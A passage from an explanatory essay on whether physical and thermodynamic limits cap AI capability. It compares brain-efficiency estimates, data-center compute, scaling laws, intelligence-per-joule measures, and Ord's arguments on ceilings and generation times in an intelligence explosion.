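That result depends heavily on what counts as computing. Counting one operation per synaptic signal gives the brain only 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times fewer than Ma and Guo find. The brain would then be further from the limit, because it would do less useful computing on the same power. Their higher figure assumes that the brain uses the information in the detailed timing of its electrical activity, and small simulations cannot establish that it does.

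| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Guo | Power for computing and communication, against Landauer's limit | 1.26 times |
| *Brain Efficiency* | Whole brain, against a conventional computer of its size | about 10 times |
| *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* | Cannell's analog multiplication, against an ideal digital one | about 19,000 times |
| The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, as Cannell reports his view | Brain, against thermodynamic limits | about a million times |
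| *Brain activity and cognition* | One bit of blowfly vision, against Landauer's limit | 17 million times |

Even the smallest gap would not make P4 true, because an AI can use more power than a brain. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared birds with planes. Birds fly very efficiently per calorie, but jet fuel is cheap, so planes can burn far more energy and go much faster. Cannell himself estimates that about 1,000 GPUs could hold one brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it on a megawatt, or one kilowatt per copy. A commenter who put the cost of that kilowatt at $2,000 a year saw no serious constraint.

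Cannell uses his estimate to argue against the scenario in which an AI becomes vastly superhuman within hours or days on the hardware that trained it, not to argue that AI will stop near human level. He expects mostly smooth but transformative growth, leading to a singularity around 2048.

### How much a single building could do

The fixed-hardware premise is the most favorable to P4 because it gives the lowest cap. The data center in New Carlisle draws 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, enough to power 52 million human brains. At least that much human thought is therefore physically possible on the building's present power supply.

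The chips installed there can do less, but how much less depends on the disputed estimates of what a brain computes. Their 1.62 × 10²¹ operations per second equal the synaptic operations of between 2 million and 23 million brains, or of only about 260 brains by Ma and Guo's figure. Memory separately limits how many different networks the chips can hold. If each brain-sized network takes 1,000 GPUs, a site equivalent to 818,000 H100s could hold about 800 different networks and run 1,000 copies of each.

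Many human-level minds are not the same as one mind smarter than any human, and the copies would duplicate some of each other's work. Still, a cap of several hundred thousand tireless researchers would be high by ordinary standards. Reaching it would require software as good as the brain's, which nobody knows how to write.

### Better software on the same computer

A better program can do the same task with fewer operations on the same hardware. Sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs at most 19 million, or about 26,000 times fewer.

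That kind of progress has to stop. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orderings. A million names have 1,000,000! possible orderings, and telling them all apart takes at least

log₂(1,000,000!) ≈ 18.5 million comparisons.

Merge sort is within 3 percent of this minimum. A program that sorts letter by letter isn't bound by it because it doesn't compare whole names, but it still has to read every name.

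A more general argument covers any task. A machine with a fixed memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so for any given test at least one of them gets the best possible score. Once the machine runs that program, rewriting its software cannot raise the score. In this sense P3 is true of a fixed machine. But a computer with one terabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible memory contents, and the argument does not show how well the best one performs. The proof for sorting has no known equivalent for scientific research or chip design. Forethought's 12 or 13 orders of magnitude for software is an unproven estimate of the remaining room for improvement.

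The method also determines how steeply capability rises with computing. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, considers a system that learns the rule behind its data by searching through possible programs. Each extra bit in the rule doubles the search. With 10¹²⁰ operations, Lloyd's limit on what the whole universe could have performed so far, the system would be guaranteed to find only rules of up to about 398 bits, roughly 50 characters of text. Increasing the number of operations by another 20 orders of magnitude would add only about 66 bits.

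Özkural takes this as a reason for a system to learn step by step. If a 400-bit rule consists of ten parts of 40 bits, and the system can recognize each part when it finds it, the search takes about 10¹³ trials instead of 10¹²⁰. A cap calculated for blind search would be wrong by more than 100 orders of magnitude for a system that could reuse what it had learned.

### What 20 orders of magnitude would buy

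Forethought's three hardware stages, from better chips to the Sun's output, add up to 20 orders of magnitude of growth in computing. Their value depends on how capability varies with the amount of computing, C.

| If capability is | 10²⁰ times as much computing gives |
|---|---|
| proportional to C | 10²⁰ times the capability |
| proportional to √C | 10 billion times |
| proportional to C⁰·¹ | 100 times |
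| 100 points now, plus 5 for each tenfold increase in C | 200 points |
| the share of test questions answered correctly, now 95 percent | at most 100 percent |

In the fourth row, capability grows as the logarithm of computing, so resources on the scale of a star only double the score. Under the power laws in the rows above, the same resources look transformative.

A machine's improvement with more computing can follow either a logarithm or a power law, depending on how its ability is measured. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses the example of Elo ratings, which rank chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength as measured by odds. If each tenfold increase in computing adds 200 points, a chess program gains 4,000 points after 20 such increases, which looks like steady linear progress. Its odds against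 its former self are then 10 billion to one, so its strength is proportional to the square root of the computing used.

A small rise in an AI agent's success rate per step can also greatly improve its chance of finishing a long job. Suppose that an agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of its steps, and that the average number of steps per mistake grows as the 0.1 power of its computing. Multiplying its computing by 10²⁰ cuts the error rate to 0.01 percent, so its success rate per step rises only from 99 to 99.99 percent. But if a job takes 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it, the agent's chance of finishing rises from 0.004 percent to 90 percent.

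Scaling laws for language models have a similar form. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, write the number of bits a model needs to encode each token of text as

ℓ(C) = ℓ∞ + aC^(−α),

where ℓ∞ is the part that no amount of computing removes. Lower is better, because a model that predicts text well can compress it more. With α = 0.05, a typical value, 20 orders of magnitude shrink the removable part tenfold. The gain from each extra joule falls about elevenfold every time C rises tenfold. These are steep diminishing returns in compression, but nobody has a formula that converts bits of compression into the ability to do research.

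A commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* made the same point with animals. A gorilla has 9.1 billion neurons in its cortex, 56 percent of the human number, but people are much more than twice as economically useful. The brains also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of neuron count, but it does show that a small difference in a physical quantity can accompany a large difference in results.

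### Intelligence per joule

Some researchers have tried to connect intelligence directly to energy, which would turn P3 into a formula. Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures in bits per joule. One measures how much a system learns about the structure of its environment per joule. The other, based on a quantity called empowerment, measures how many different outcomes the system's actions can reliably bring about. Control over eight equally likely outcomes, for example, counts as three bits.

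The derived limit on learning is the same as the limit on erasing bits, about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, because a system with a fixed memory must overwrite old information to keep new information.

The limit holds only if the energy count includes everything the system uses up. Takahashi and Hayashi prove this with a system that is given blank memory, without counting the energy used to prepare it. Copying data into blank memory is reversible, so in principle the system can learn any number of bits while releasing as little heat as its designers like. Counting the energy used to prepare the memory restores the limit. An AI system that keeps the same machines is subject to the limit once its memory is full. A system that buys new drives can appear to avoid the limit, unless the count includes the energy needed to make and blank them.

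Their worked example compares two small language models, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion more joules to train and compresses a billion tokens of test text by an extra 450 million bits, or about 0.1 bits per joule. This result is proportional to the length of the test text, so using ten billion tokens would raise it to about 1 bit per joule.

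A firmer comparison with the limit uses the model's memory. The larger model has a billion parameters of 16 bits each, so it can store at most 16 billion bits. Training it used about 7.3 billion joules, so it learned at most 2.2 bits per joule, which is 20 orders of magnitude below the limit. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute today's diminishing returns to algorithms and engineering losses, and add that learning more structure does not guarantee success at any goal.

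Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, measures intelligence by performance on a list of tasks. Each task has a weight and a score between 0 and 1, and the weighted scores add up to the system's intelligence, I. If N is the number of irreversible bit operations, Perrier assumes that

I ≤ αN,

where α is the most intelligence that one such operation can yield. Each operation releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, multiplied by an overhead factor F for inefficient hardware. A system that runs for a time τ therefore needs at least

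F × kT ln 2 / (ατ)

watts per unit of intelligence.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inequality I ≤ αN assumes P3. Perrier defends P3 by arguing that planning requires a system to merge or forget imagined futures, which is irreversible. With Bennett's reversible method, however, a machine can explore many possibilities without erasing them one by one. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the link between intelligence and irreversible operations generalizes. Even if the link holds, better software can raise α, and the theory sets no maximum for α.

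Under this definition, measured intelligence also has a ceiling, because a system with a perfect score on every task cannot score higher, however much energy it uses. Measuring any further improvement would require harder tasks.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) reviews several, including one that defines intelligence as goal-directed work per unit of irreversible information. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measures the accuracy of language models against the joules each query uses, and does not address fundamental limits. Between April 2024 and August 2025, newer models and chips tended to give better answers for less energy. Such measurements can track efficiency from year to year, but they don't show where the improvement will end.

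### Ceilings below the physical one

Growth could stop well before computing runs out. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, and only some of them involve hardware.

- Intelligence itself may have limits. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, could still lose a game that was stacked against it, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- Resources limit even the best hardware and algorithms. If a mind that used a whole galaxy would be smarter than one that used a single star, reaching that level would take a very long time.
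- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its computing than some other kind of program would.
- Training data may be missing for some skills, especially those that people cannot put into words.
- The AI system that starts the process may have flaws that stop it early.

Unlimited computing would remove only the hardware ceilings. Ord points out that much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. In fields without such checks, performance might level off however much computing an AI had. P3 could then be true but irrelevant, because something other than computing would limit performance.

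Ord also argues that growth may hit a speed limit before it hits a ceiling. He calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time. To reach infinity by a given date, a system has to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation time has to shrink toward zero fast enough for all the rounds to fit. Larger gains per round cannot make up for a fixed generation time, because only a finite number of rounds would fit, and a finite number of finite gains is finite.

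Rounds of improvement take very different amounts of time. Changing the software tools around a model can take seconds, training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips can take decades. The fastest rounds change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to stop producing gains unless the slower parts improve too. He thinks it very unlikely that the time per round could come arbitrarily close to zero.

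A minimum time per round would change Solomonoff's example, in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last. If no round can take less than one month, the first six doublings take 47.5 months, so at four years the speed is 64 times the original. After that it doubles every month. A gain of 20 orders of magnitude takes 67 doublings, or about nine years from the start. With a minimum of three months, roughly the time Davidson and colleagues allow for training a new model, it would take about 19 and a half years. Rounds that brought tenfold gains would shorten this considerably.

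This matters for the "near" form of P4. At the four-year mark, the system in the example has used fewer than two of its 20 orders of magnitude, so the minimum generation time limits its growth long before the physical cap does. Ord expects a similar sequence for real AI. Growth would accelerate while automation shortened each round, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds could not get shorter, and level off near whichever ceiling came first.

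He does not find this reassuring. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.
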